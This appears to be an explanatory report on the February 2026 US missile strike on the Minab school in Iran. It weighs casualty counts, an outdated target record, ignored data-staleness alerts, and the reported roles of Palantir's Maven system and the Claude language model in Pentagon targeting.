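# The US strike on the Minab school in Iran and the role of AI in Pentagon targeting

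## The strike and the question it raised about AI

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which operates alongside Iran's regular military to protect the Islamic Republic. Missiles hit the compound the same day.

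The Minab strike soon led to an argument about artificial intelligence. US forces had prepared for the war using the Maven Smart System (Maven), Palantir software for combining intelligence, managing targets and planning strikes. Critics asked whether Maven had helped to put a school on the target list. Others blamed old intelligence and the people who failed to check it. The Pentagon had not published its full inquiry by September 2026, so this account relies partly on video, satellite images and munition fragments, and partly on anonymous officials.

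### The morning of 28 February

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, during Ramadan. AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from footage, satellite images and interviews, mostly with people who asked for anonymity because they feared retribution. Boys and girls went to separate parts of a two-storey building with bright murals. More than thirty schools in Iran share the name Shajareh Tayyebeh and serve families close to the Guard or to other state institutions. Some of the Minab pupils were children of officers at the base next door. Others came from the city's mostly Baluch and Sunni population.

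The school building was once part of the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Military Times article by Livingstone (2026), cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. The US apparently never updated its record of the site to reflect the change.

Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff decided to send the children home and called their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Many pupils lived in outlying villages and had to wait for a car, according to testimony in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Principals and teachers stayed behind to get them out, and most of those who stayed died. A Minab resident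 told AP about a father who collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two small relatives, aged six and seven. They told him their own father was on his way, and ten minutes later the man who had offered the lift heard the explosions.

### Where the accounts differ

The time of the strike is uncertain by up to an hour. Wang and Hall (2026) write in Time that calls to parents went out at about 10 and a missile hit the school less than an hour later. A witness account from the Iranian news agency ISNA (2026) puts the first explosion at 11:22, and a reconstruction by Sky News and Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, puts it at about the same minute. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, placed the strike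 between 10:30 and 11:30. The later time looks better supported, and it means that more than an hour passed between the national closure notice and the first explosion, with children still at the school.

Counts of the missiles differ largely because they cover different areas. A Reuters visual investigation, published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school. Bellingcat, which investigates using publicly available material, describes in *Two Waves of Bombing* a video shot from 2.5 kilometres away that shows at least ten missiles hitting the area. The UN mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and two hits on the school alone. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*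 (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, also reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. AP could not verify the number.

People also use "second strike" for two separate events. In Middle East Eye's *Iranian girls killed by 'double-tap' strikes on Minab school*, two Red Crescent medics and the parent of a dead child described a second missile hitting the school itself. One of the medics said that staff had moved a group of pupils into the prayer hall after the first blast. The UN mission gave a similar account, in which the first munition hit the lower floor and, after a brief interval, another hit the upper floor, where children had gone. In ISNA's account, the first two explosions were only 25 seconds apart, which seems too short for anyone to lead a group of children to another room. But ISNA's witness was outside the school and thought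 the missiles were hitting a clinic, so the two explosions may have hit different buildings.

Some hours after the school was hit, missiles struck the neighbourhood again. Forensic Architecture and Sky News found that families and rescuers were still there, Democracy Now! reported. Bellingcat also distinguishes a morning wave of strikes from a later one, and it places the hit on the school in the morning based on the position of the sun in footage of the damaged building. The later strikes endangered rescuers, but the evidence for them does not show that the school was hit again.

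### The dead

For months nobody outside Iran could make an independent count. The government shut down the internet on the day of the attack and kept most foreign journalists out of the country, and no public list of names appeared. The explosions had also torn many bodies apart. The Minab resident told AP that by the evening of the attack, doctors at the local hospital estimated they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Some early foreign coverage, including The Irish Times' *US Tomahawk hit naval base beside Iranian school, new video shows* (2026), used 175, a number Bellingcat attributes to Iranian media.

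On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency, Mizan, reported that 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents had been killed. Those figures add up to 150 people, including 120 children, but the same announcement gave the number of schoolchildren as "at least 110". In April Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, again including 120 pupils, but now with 73 boys and 47 girls. Identifying the remains took far longer. In July Iranian officials said that DNA tests had matched 62 fragments to 32 pupils, which suggests how unreliable a body count from the first days could be.

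The most careful outside count comes from Airwars, a London group that documents civilian deaths in war. Its researchers spent months searching open sources to identify each victim. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that they identified 157 people by name: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed in total and 95 to 111 were injured.

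| Total dead | Children | Who gave the figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 175 | No breakdown | Iranian media, early March | Repeated by The Irish Times and others |
| 168 | More than 100 under 12, according to Livingstone | Iranian authorities and state media | No public list of names |
| 150 | 120 | Iran's judiciary, 3 March | Breakdown into pupils, teachers and parents |
| 156 | 120 | Minab's prosecutor, April | Final official toll |
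| 157 to 168 | 123 | Airwars | Victims identified by name from open sources |
| More than 150 | At least 123 | Bloomberg, September, as summarised by Erfan | Investigation that drew on unnamed officials |

The number 168 is sometimes given as the number of children killed and sometimes as the total number of dead. UN statements explain some of the confusion. On 4 March, a UN panel of experts said, citing reports, that more than 160 children had died (TimesLIVE, 2026). In late March, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, used 168 for all the dead, referring to "a reported 168 pupils, teachers, school staff, and their loved ones" (OHCHR, *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*). Sara Hossain, who chairs the fact-finding mission, also meant all the dead when she told the Human Rights Council that the attack had killed over 168 people (GICJ, *Crimes Against Humanity and the Human Rights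 Impact of External Military Strikes*).

Military Times attributed its figure of at least 168 dead to "UN and Iranian officials". The figure seems to have come from Iran and been repeated by UN officials. By September the mission was using a lower figure, at least 156. Every count that separates children from adults gives between 120 and 123 children, so the claim that 168 children died is wrong. Both official Iranian breakdowns list more boys than girls among the victims, contrary to the common belief that nearly all were girls.

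### Whose missile it was

The best-known evidence is a three-second clip from Iran's Mehr news agency. It shows a missile diving onto a building in the compound, and the dust mixing with smoke from earlier hits. Trevor Ball of Bellingcat worked out where the clip was filmed and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which US ships and submarines launch. Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165* reports that AP independently confirmed the location. As far as weapons experts know, the United States is the only party to this war that has Tomahawks.

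The clip is weaker evidence about the school than its fame suggests, because the missile in it lands on the base. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture places the recognisable Tomahawk in the later wave, after the school had been hit. The case that the United States hit the school rests on several pieces of evidence together. Amnesty International examined more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs, including pictures of munition remnants. Specialist organisations asked by the UN mission to identify the munition also concluded that it was a Tomahawk. Experts who studied satellite images for AP thought the school was probably hit in the same rapid sequence as the compound. The United States had taken southern Iran as its area of operations, while Israel concentrated on the north. Unnamed US officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military investigation also pointed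 to American forces.

President Trump first blamed Iran, then suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, and in late June told reporters, "I don't think it was us." No US official has produced evidence for an Iranian Tomahawk. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's report in September. In their statements, they attacked the Human Rights Council but offered no other explanation of the damage. The attribution to the US seems to lack only a formal admission.

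The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. It also found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile and damage spilling over from the base. This second finding matters more for the argument about AI because, if it is right, the weapon hit the target its operators had chosen and the mistake came before the launch. Consistent with this, a US official told AP anonymously that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) notes that civil society groups the mission considered credible also thought failures of verification were the most likely explanation. However, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior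 Iranian commander at the site. If so, US forces may have been wrong about who was there as well as about what the building was.

### From target record to strike

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military command responsible for the Middle East, ran the American side of the war. A target starts as a target record, a database entry describing what the site is, where it is and why US forces may attack it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the main databases of foreign military sites. Planners then nominate the site for attack. Analysts check that the intelligence is accurate, which is called vetting, and staff check that an attack would be lawful and serve the mission, which is called validation. Specialists may add a civilian-harm review of who lives, works or studies nearby and what the weapon could do to them. The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such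 as schools and hospitals. A commander approves the target, and a crew fires. Targets that planners choose and study in advance are called deliberate targets. Others turn up during the fighting and leave less time for checks. A fixed building struck by a cruise missile on the first morning of a planned campaign looks very much like a deliberate target.

### What AI might have done

Software can be used at almost any of these stages. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that it provides information or recommendations and a person decides. It also works with a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, like those behind chatbots. People who say AI was to blame for Minab might therefore mean several different things.

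The software might have proposed the school as a target. It might have carried forward a record that was already wrong and failed to flag the mismatch with newer images. Or it might have worked properly but produced targets so quickly that reviewers had too little time to check them, or accepted its output without enough checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It is also possible that AI played no part in this particular target, and that the same outdated record would have led to the same building without it. The remedy depends on which of these happened. A better model might help if the software misread the site, but it would do little if reviewers had no time to check.

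Public discussion has tended to conflate these, and it came in two bursts. Livingstone's article appeared on 24 March 2026, less than four weeks after the strike, and drew on a Ukrainian drone developer who saw Minab as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The debate revived in September. The UN mission published its report on the 17th, and a day later Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", is too strong, because the officials listed several causes and the Pentagon has not released the review. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), published on 24 September, treats the strike as a major case study in the risks of AI, but traces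 the basic problem to the military's failure to update its record of the site after the site changed, a kind of problem much older than Maven.

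## How the school remained listed as a military target

The target record for Minab was probably accurate at first, because the building was then part of the Guard's base. The record did not change for about ten years after the building became a school.

Satellite images of the site from those years are public, but the target record is secret. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to American news organisations. They agree that old information was the problem. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error, and sources told CNN and The New York Times much the same. But many of these people were describing the same preliminary military investigation, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

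### What the record held and who kept it

According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, each target in the DIA's database has a numbered "basic encyclopedia" entry, which can cover a whole facility with many buildings. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, assumes that the entire Minab compound had one number and that planners attached several aim points to it, including one on the building that later became the school. In this account, the target then stayed for years in a contingency plan for war with Iran and passed repeated routine reviews.

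That is an outsider's guess about how such plans work and doesn't prove anything about this one, but it would explain a difference between two reports. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's CNN article, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, describes outdated information on the nearby naval base. Newser's *Iranian School Appeared on US List of Targets* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting, says the school itself was on an American target list. They can both be true if the entry was for the base and the school was one of its aim points.

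The DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency typically produce targets for airstrikes, according to a former senior defense official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a repost of a Guardian article. The official said the geospatial agency, which studies satellite imagery, uses the images to build target databases in Maven. CENTCOM then turns a target entry into coordinates for a missile. Its officers created the coordinates for the school strike from outdated DIA data, according to The New York Times' account of the preliminary investigation, which also appeared in Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

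One organisation maintained the description of the site and another used it for targeting. When work is divided this way, each can easily assume that the other has looked at a recent image.

### An old database and its late replacement

The main database of foreign military sites, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its intended successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is more automated and uses AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report, describes the move to MARS as years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. Old entries were already a familiar problem during the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, when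 target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

When an analyst sees a change in an image, the target record stays the same until somebody enters the change by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, according to the same report. An analyst could therefore record a correct observation in one of them without updating the target record.

There is little evidence that MARS would have prevented the strike if the Pentagon had finished it on time. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report of 7 July, says that both MARS and the older system indicated that information needed updating before use. If so, MARS had the same stale information about Iran, or at least showed that it was stale. Moving old entries into MARS would not have corrected them. MARS would have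 helped only if it had also brought in observations from the disconnected tools, or compared entries with new imagery and alerted a person to the mismatch.

According to the same report, staff had to update a target's record before relying on it for a strike, no matter when it was last reviewed. Under that rule, a record could safely go untouched for years as long as someone always updated it before an attack. Nobody updated the school's record before the Minab strike.

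### What the images showed

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the Guard's base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separates them and the school has its own entrance. CNN relied on this pair of images in July, and they are consistent with Amnesty International's dating of the wall. Newswav reports that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard, according to Respekt's *CNN* (2026), a Czech summary of the July report.

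AP's own satellite analysis, done shortly after the attack, found that the school and other places hit that day had features visible from the air that could have identified them as civilian, according to Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. Newswav adds that a wall went up around a nearby clinic between 2022 and 2024. The area kept changing, so even an analyst who had corrected the entry in 2016 would have needed to look again several years later.

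The table sets these changes beside what the press accounts reveal about American records.

| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base in one compound | Building treated as part of a naval facility |
| 2016 | Fence and separate school entrance | No update |
| 2017 | Play area visible on Google Earth | No update |
| 2019 | Building in use as an elementary school | Analyst notes the change in a separate tool, but the target database stays the same |
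| 2022 to 2024 | Wall goes up around a nearby clinic | No reported update |
| December 2025 | Dozens of children in the schoolyard | Information on the site about ten years old |
| February 2026 | School open on the morning of the strike | Warnings that the information is out of date, and approval by commanders |

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the changes in the imagery "subtle". That seems fair for the fence alone, since military bases have many internal walls and an analyst with thousands of sites to cover could miss one. It is harder to accept for the whole series of changes, because a building with its own gate, a play area and a yard full of children does not look much like a naval facility.

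The age of the images does not fully explain the error either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the fence, the entrance and the play area were already there. CNN's sources described information more than ten years old. The older information may have been a description of the site written before the school separated from the base, and the imagery a later picture that somebody attached or consulted without changing the description. If so, newer satellite images would not have been enough unless someone also checked them against the description.

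### What anyone could find online

The school was not hard to find online, where Reuters documented a colourful website and a presence going back years. Semafor notes, citing Reuters, that Iranian business listings also included the school, and argues that a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. It reports that human analysts either missed this public information or failed to add it to the database used for targeting, and the latter would mean that someone knew about the school.

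An analyst checking this site would have started from its coordinates, most naturally on a map service that showed the play area. Searching by name would have taken some care, because many Iranian schools share the name and the analyst would have had to match a listing to the right building.

The public sources also undercut the idea that Iran had concealed the school. It looked military in an old record because it was beside a Guard base. American analysts did not need an informant or a special collection effort to learn of the school, and at least one of them had already noticed it.

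### The note that never reached the target list

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the information never reached the commanders who later approved the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that a surveillance tool "picked up the changes", which sounds like automatic detection. Harici and The Decoder both say a person noticed them, which seems the better reading.

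The exact wording of the note is not public. A statement that the building was now a school would be a clear reason to delete the aim point, while a description of physical changes, for example a new wall and entrance, would be a reason for another analyst to look more closely. Press accounts mention changes at the site, which is consistent with either wording.

Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat from Virginia, put the case more strongly in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 July. Citing public reporting, Kaine (2026) wrote that an analyst had raised concerns about the site "as early as 2019" and that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". One of his questions assumes that American intelligence warned that the school should come off the target list, which the reporting he relies on does not quite show. He also asks why the analyst's concerns were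 "ignored", but according to the Los Angeles Times, the people who managed the target list never saw them.

Who is to blame depends on whether officials saw the note. If they read it and kept the target anyway, they made a bad decision and should be able to explain it. If the note sat in a tool that targeting staff did not use, the analyst may have reasonably believed that recording the change was enough, and nobody who handled the target later knew about the note. Kaine addresses this in his letter by asking what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens to the target afterward.

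His claim about revalidation has some separate support from The Decoder, which reports that officials reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database. This is worse than neglect, because people had the record in front of them and passed it. They could have done so because the intelligence is tested in vetting, not validation. A reviewer who validated the target from the existing entry would have seen a Guard naval facility and reached a reasonable answer from a false premise. Kaine may be using the word more loosely, and neither he nor the press accounts say when the reviews took place or who carried them out. Still, if each review began from the same entry, repeated reviews would have added confidence in the target without adding information.

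### Warnings about old data

Commanders never saw the 2019 note, but CNN reported in July that they did receive another warning. Three people familiar with the decisions said that the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets showed senior officers alerts that the intelligence behind targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams quotes the report. Harici adds that a target needed a senior officer's approval to join the strike list. Commanders approved the targets anyway, including the one that led to the school strike. Two of the three sources said that commanders did so out of "expediency", to avoid slowing the supply of targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike.

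The alerts concerned the age of the information and did not identify a school, so an officer who read one would have learned that the entry might be wrong but not how. They also applied to so many targets that they did little to help officers pick out the one where a strike would kill children. Commanders who took every alert seriously would have had to delay strikes, find more analysts or drop targets from the opening attack.

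People might click past an alert for these reasons, but that does not make it reasonable to do so. The alert showed which step was missing, so even an officer who did not know about the school could have insisted that someone look at a recent picture first.

CNN's account and the Los Angeles Times account fit together quite well, though one can seem to blame reckless commanders and the other broken databases. The specific fact stayed in a disconnected tool, and only the general warning reached the people who approved the list. CNN's account does weaken the possible defence that commanders had no reason to doubt the database.

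The only evidence for the alerts is anonymous testimony to one news organisation. Nobody has published a screenshot, a log or the rule that required an update. Officials have not denied the story. A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians. The Pentagon referred questions to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the investigation. The DIA did not directly address questions about the flaws in its databases and the slow move to MARS. Its spokesperson said instead that its assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis. President Trump came closest to a public acknowledgement when he told Fox News in July that "it is possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake led to the incident, but he also said he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

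### Too few analysts for too many targets

After Trump decided to attack Iran, military officials and intelligence analysts had thousands of targets to update, and they did not finish before the first strikes. According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Pentagon leaders pushed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly, both in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. The burden fell on CENTCOM and the analysts who screened the targets.

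They chose to update the records of mobile targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft that seemed to pose the most direct threat to American forces, and left fixed sites for later. This order made sense because a launcher can move in an hour, but it did nothing to catch changes in how a building was used.

Analysts had treated the Guard base at Minab as too unimportant to update its listing before the war, yet missiles hit it on the first morning. If there was time to check only part of the target list, commanders could have struck the checked targets first and held the rest until someone had reviewed them. Fixed sites are the easiest to postpone because they don't move. There may have been a military reason to hit the base immediately, such as stopping boats from leaving or reaching a commander thought to be there, but no official has publicly given one.

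The February rush explains only the last few weeks of a ten-year failure. The best explanation on record for the rest comes from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's software, and later became the first director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field. He said it had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Counterterrorism strikes mostly involve small numbers of people whom analysts watch closely, whereas a war against a state requires up-to-date records on thousands of buildings. Keeping those records is slow, unglamorous work, and nobody notices it has been neglected until such a war starts.

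Shanahan said that a command still has no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of its intelligence. The shortage made errors in the database likely, but it was also a known weakness, which gave CENTCOM more reason to check before firing.

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike was unlikely to be the result of new technology and probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Maven's failure to flag the record complicates the claim about technology. "Human error" is also a little too simple, because it suggests one person's slip, while later reporting describes several offices that each missed the same thing over many years.

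### The intelligence review after the strike

One of CNN's sources said military officials knew within days that outdated information had caused the mistake. Their next steps are relevant to whether other records were also outdated.

After a strike, the US military carries out a "battle damage assessment" in three phases. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target and how much damage it did. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that both were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility. In the third phase, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Three sources told CNN that this phase almost always begins immediately after a noteworthy strike, but as of early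 July nobody had ordered it for Minab.

This delay came after the attack and did not contribute to it, but the war continued, and a full review of how the entry went wrong could have helped commanders find similar entries before striking those sites. Cohen's sources also said that CENTCOM had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews with the service members involved, so only a handful of officers could see it. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" and linked its caution to an episode the year before, when a DIA third-phase assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The finding leaked, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

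A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying the initial review had shown that the incident needed a thorough investigation by someone independent of CENTCOM and of any agency with a role in the strike. This investigation was meant to replace the third phase. The argument is partly convincing, since the DIA maintains the databases and would have been examining its own work. But it addresses a concern about blame and doesn't explain who was looking for other outdated entries in the meantime. One of Cohen's sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time.

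The same official said the investigation was taking so long because the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is one of the few comments from the government's side that supports tracing the error to the record's longer history rather than to a single bad decision in February.

### Where one correction would have been enough

The first chance to correct the listing came by 2016, when the fence and the new entrance were both visible. Without advanced software, an analyst could have left the base in the database, deleted any aim point on the school and added the building to the no-strike list.

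The correction would have been even easier in 2019, because someone had already noticed the change. One person could have copied the observation into the MIDB, or someone on the targeting side could have searched the other tool. This is probably the most frustrating of the missed chances, because the government already had the information in one of its own systems.

Reviewers could have caught the error at each later review if they had looked beyond the existing entry. A current satellite image or a public map would have been enough. Software could do some of this checking of old records.

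The last opportunity to correct the error that the reporting describes came when commanders approved the targets. They could have refused any fixed target with an outstanding warning until an analyst had cleared it. Unlike the other corrections, this would have worked even if nobody knew about the school in advance, and it would also have protected people near other sites with old entries. It would have removed some targets from the opening attack.

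A corrected record might not have saved everyone at the school. The base next door would still have been a target, and Newswav counts at least six precise strikes inside it that day, close to a building full of children. The UN mission's finding about a senior Iranian commander adds to the doubt. If American planners believed he was in the school building, they had a reason to hit it beyond the old entry. With an accurate record, they would have known they were about to fire at a school and would have had to decide whether to go ahead.

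## What the Maven targeting software does

Maven shows old database entries on the same map as objects that AI has just found in an image, and both kinds of target go through the same approval steps. But an entry like the one for Minab can be wrong because nobody updated it, while a detection in drone video can be wrong because the software mistook one object for another.

Outsiders know Maven mainly from Palantir's demonstrations, military exercises and interviews. CENTCOM's configuration of the system on 28 February is secret, so public descriptions cover what Maven can do, which may differ from what it did that morning.

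### From drone video to targeting platform

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up a team to apply AI to the problem. Maven's core function was object detection, which the think-tank report *Sensing the Threat 2026* (SCSP, 2026) defines as automatically identifying and labelling objects of interest in images and video. In December 2017 the team took its first algorithm to the Middle East to work on footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

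Google was an early partner on Project Maven but withdrew in 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter opposing the work. Palantir then became the main company on the project. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, says that Palantir makes the interface, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others make the AI that recognises objects.

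The platform took shape in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), developers revised the software in 90-day cycles while soldiers tested it, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. At least 21 companies took part.

The word "Maven" can mean the Pentagon programme, the recognition models or Palantir's platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the programme's target recognition from the platform that displays the results, but press accounts often don't. A figure for "Maven's accuracy" describes the recognition models, while the claim that Maven replaced eight or nine older systems is about the platform.

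### The parts of the system

Much of Maven is ordinary software for storing, displaying and passing on information.

| Part | What it does | AI or ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections | Bring images, radar, intercepted signals and target records together | Ordinary data integration |
| Image recognition | Finds and labels objects in images and video | AI |
| Shared map | Shows forces, possible targets and protected places | Ordinary mapping software, which also displays AI results |
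| Target workflow | Moves each target through review and approval | Ordinary, with some steps automated |
| Matching | Ranks weapons and units for a strike | A recommendation algorithm, which may or may not use AI |
| Damage assessment | Stores reports and helps analysts judge the result | Ordinary storage, with AI for some of the analysis |
| Language models | Search, summarise and answer questions | AI, added in late 2024 |

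Manson reported that CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data sources include drone video, ground radar, intercepted communications and synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images through cloud and at night. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) also lists the DIA's databases and open sources, possibly including social media posts about enemy movements.

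Many sensors use their own data formats. Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts collected from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it.

Connecting the sources saves much of this work, but it doesn't check whether the data are true. It also helps only with sources that somebody has connected, and the 2019 note about the Minab site never reached the target database.

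Image recognition is the oldest AI in the system. A model learns from many images in which people have marked the objects. In a new image, it looks for similar patterns, draws a box around each likely object and attaches a label and a confidence score. In Maven, a yellow box appears on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or reject the label. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain*, which draws on Palantir demonstrations and military teaching material, says that three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection and send it into the targeting process.

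Manson describes the map as "Google Earth for war". White dots carry information such as a location's elevation and coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. According to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, the map can also show places on the no-strike list. All users share the same live view, although their role and security clearance limit what they can open. The shared view helps them work together, but it also means they share any error in the underlying record.

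The AI depends heavily on the database. For example, The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report on military AI, says users can ask for every missile launcher near a hospital. Image recognition might find the launchers, but the hospital locations would probably come from stored data. If a hospital is missing from that data, the search will miss the launcher beside it, however good the image recognition is.

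Maven displays targets on a screen that resembles office project-management software. Columns represent the stages of a decision, and each target moves across them from left to right until an officer approves or rejects it. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, based on interviews with Palantir staff in May 2026, that parts of the process can run automatically, so that a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

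Once a user has selected a target, Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft, ships or other forces that could strike it. Pentagon demonstrations show it comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that it also recommends weapons, taking into account stock levels and past performance. It is unclear from public descriptions how much of this is AI. Simple rules can sort aircraft by distance and fuel, but predicting how well a weapon will work might involve a model trained on past strikes. Because the ranking starts from a target that a user has already selected, it is not evidence that the target is military.

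After a strike, Maven can store damage assessments and send new images back to analysts. According to the Wall Street Journal report, AI can also combine pictures, radar, heat readings and other measurements into a list of possible conclusions about the damage. Klare (2026) goes further in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writing that the combined system can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. If so, a mistaken damage assessment could affect the next round of strikes.

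### What language models were reported to do

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Palantir's other software. By then Maven's image recognition and data integration had been running for years. The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, whose chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

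The best-documented uses are fairly mundane. Unpublished Palantir material that CSIS reviewed describes one tool for analysing uploaded documents and another for building assistants that can access an organisation's information. A third lets people build language-model functions without writing code. Language models also help staff search the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies.

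Language models can also affect how analysts understand a battle. In a Palantir demonstration that NDTV describes, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images, and the analyst asks a chatbot about it. Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image recognition. He also said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

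Reports disagree about whether Claude proposed targets in Iran. The strongest claim is from The Washington Post, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Two people told the newspaper that before the war "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare similarly writes that commanders can ask the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or senior commanders in order of strategic importance.

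Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. The New York Times article that Oman Observer republished says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Defense One also concludes that Claude does not directly recommend targets, and describes it as an interface that helps coordinate the system's other parts. Semafor says Maven suggests targets, while Claude only scans and summarises documents. Baker argues that the language model was never the important part of the system.

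Some of the disagreement may be about wording. If a planner asked in ordinary English for all the naval bases in southern Iran, most important first, Claude could turn the request into a database search, and Maven could return existing records with their coordinates. One person might say that Claude had suggested those targets, and another that it had only helped to find them. The Washington Post's sentence describes the two systems together and doesn't show which of them chose or ranked anything.

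How Claude was used would matter most in the ranking of sites. Claude had little influence on what American forces struck first if planners had set fixed criteria and it only displayed the results, but a good deal more if it judged each site's importance from documents, even with a person approving every strike. No public log or test shows which is closer to the truth. Batir's description makes Baker's dismissal look too strong, since a model that picks out patterns among thousands of detections can affect which ones an analyst examines.

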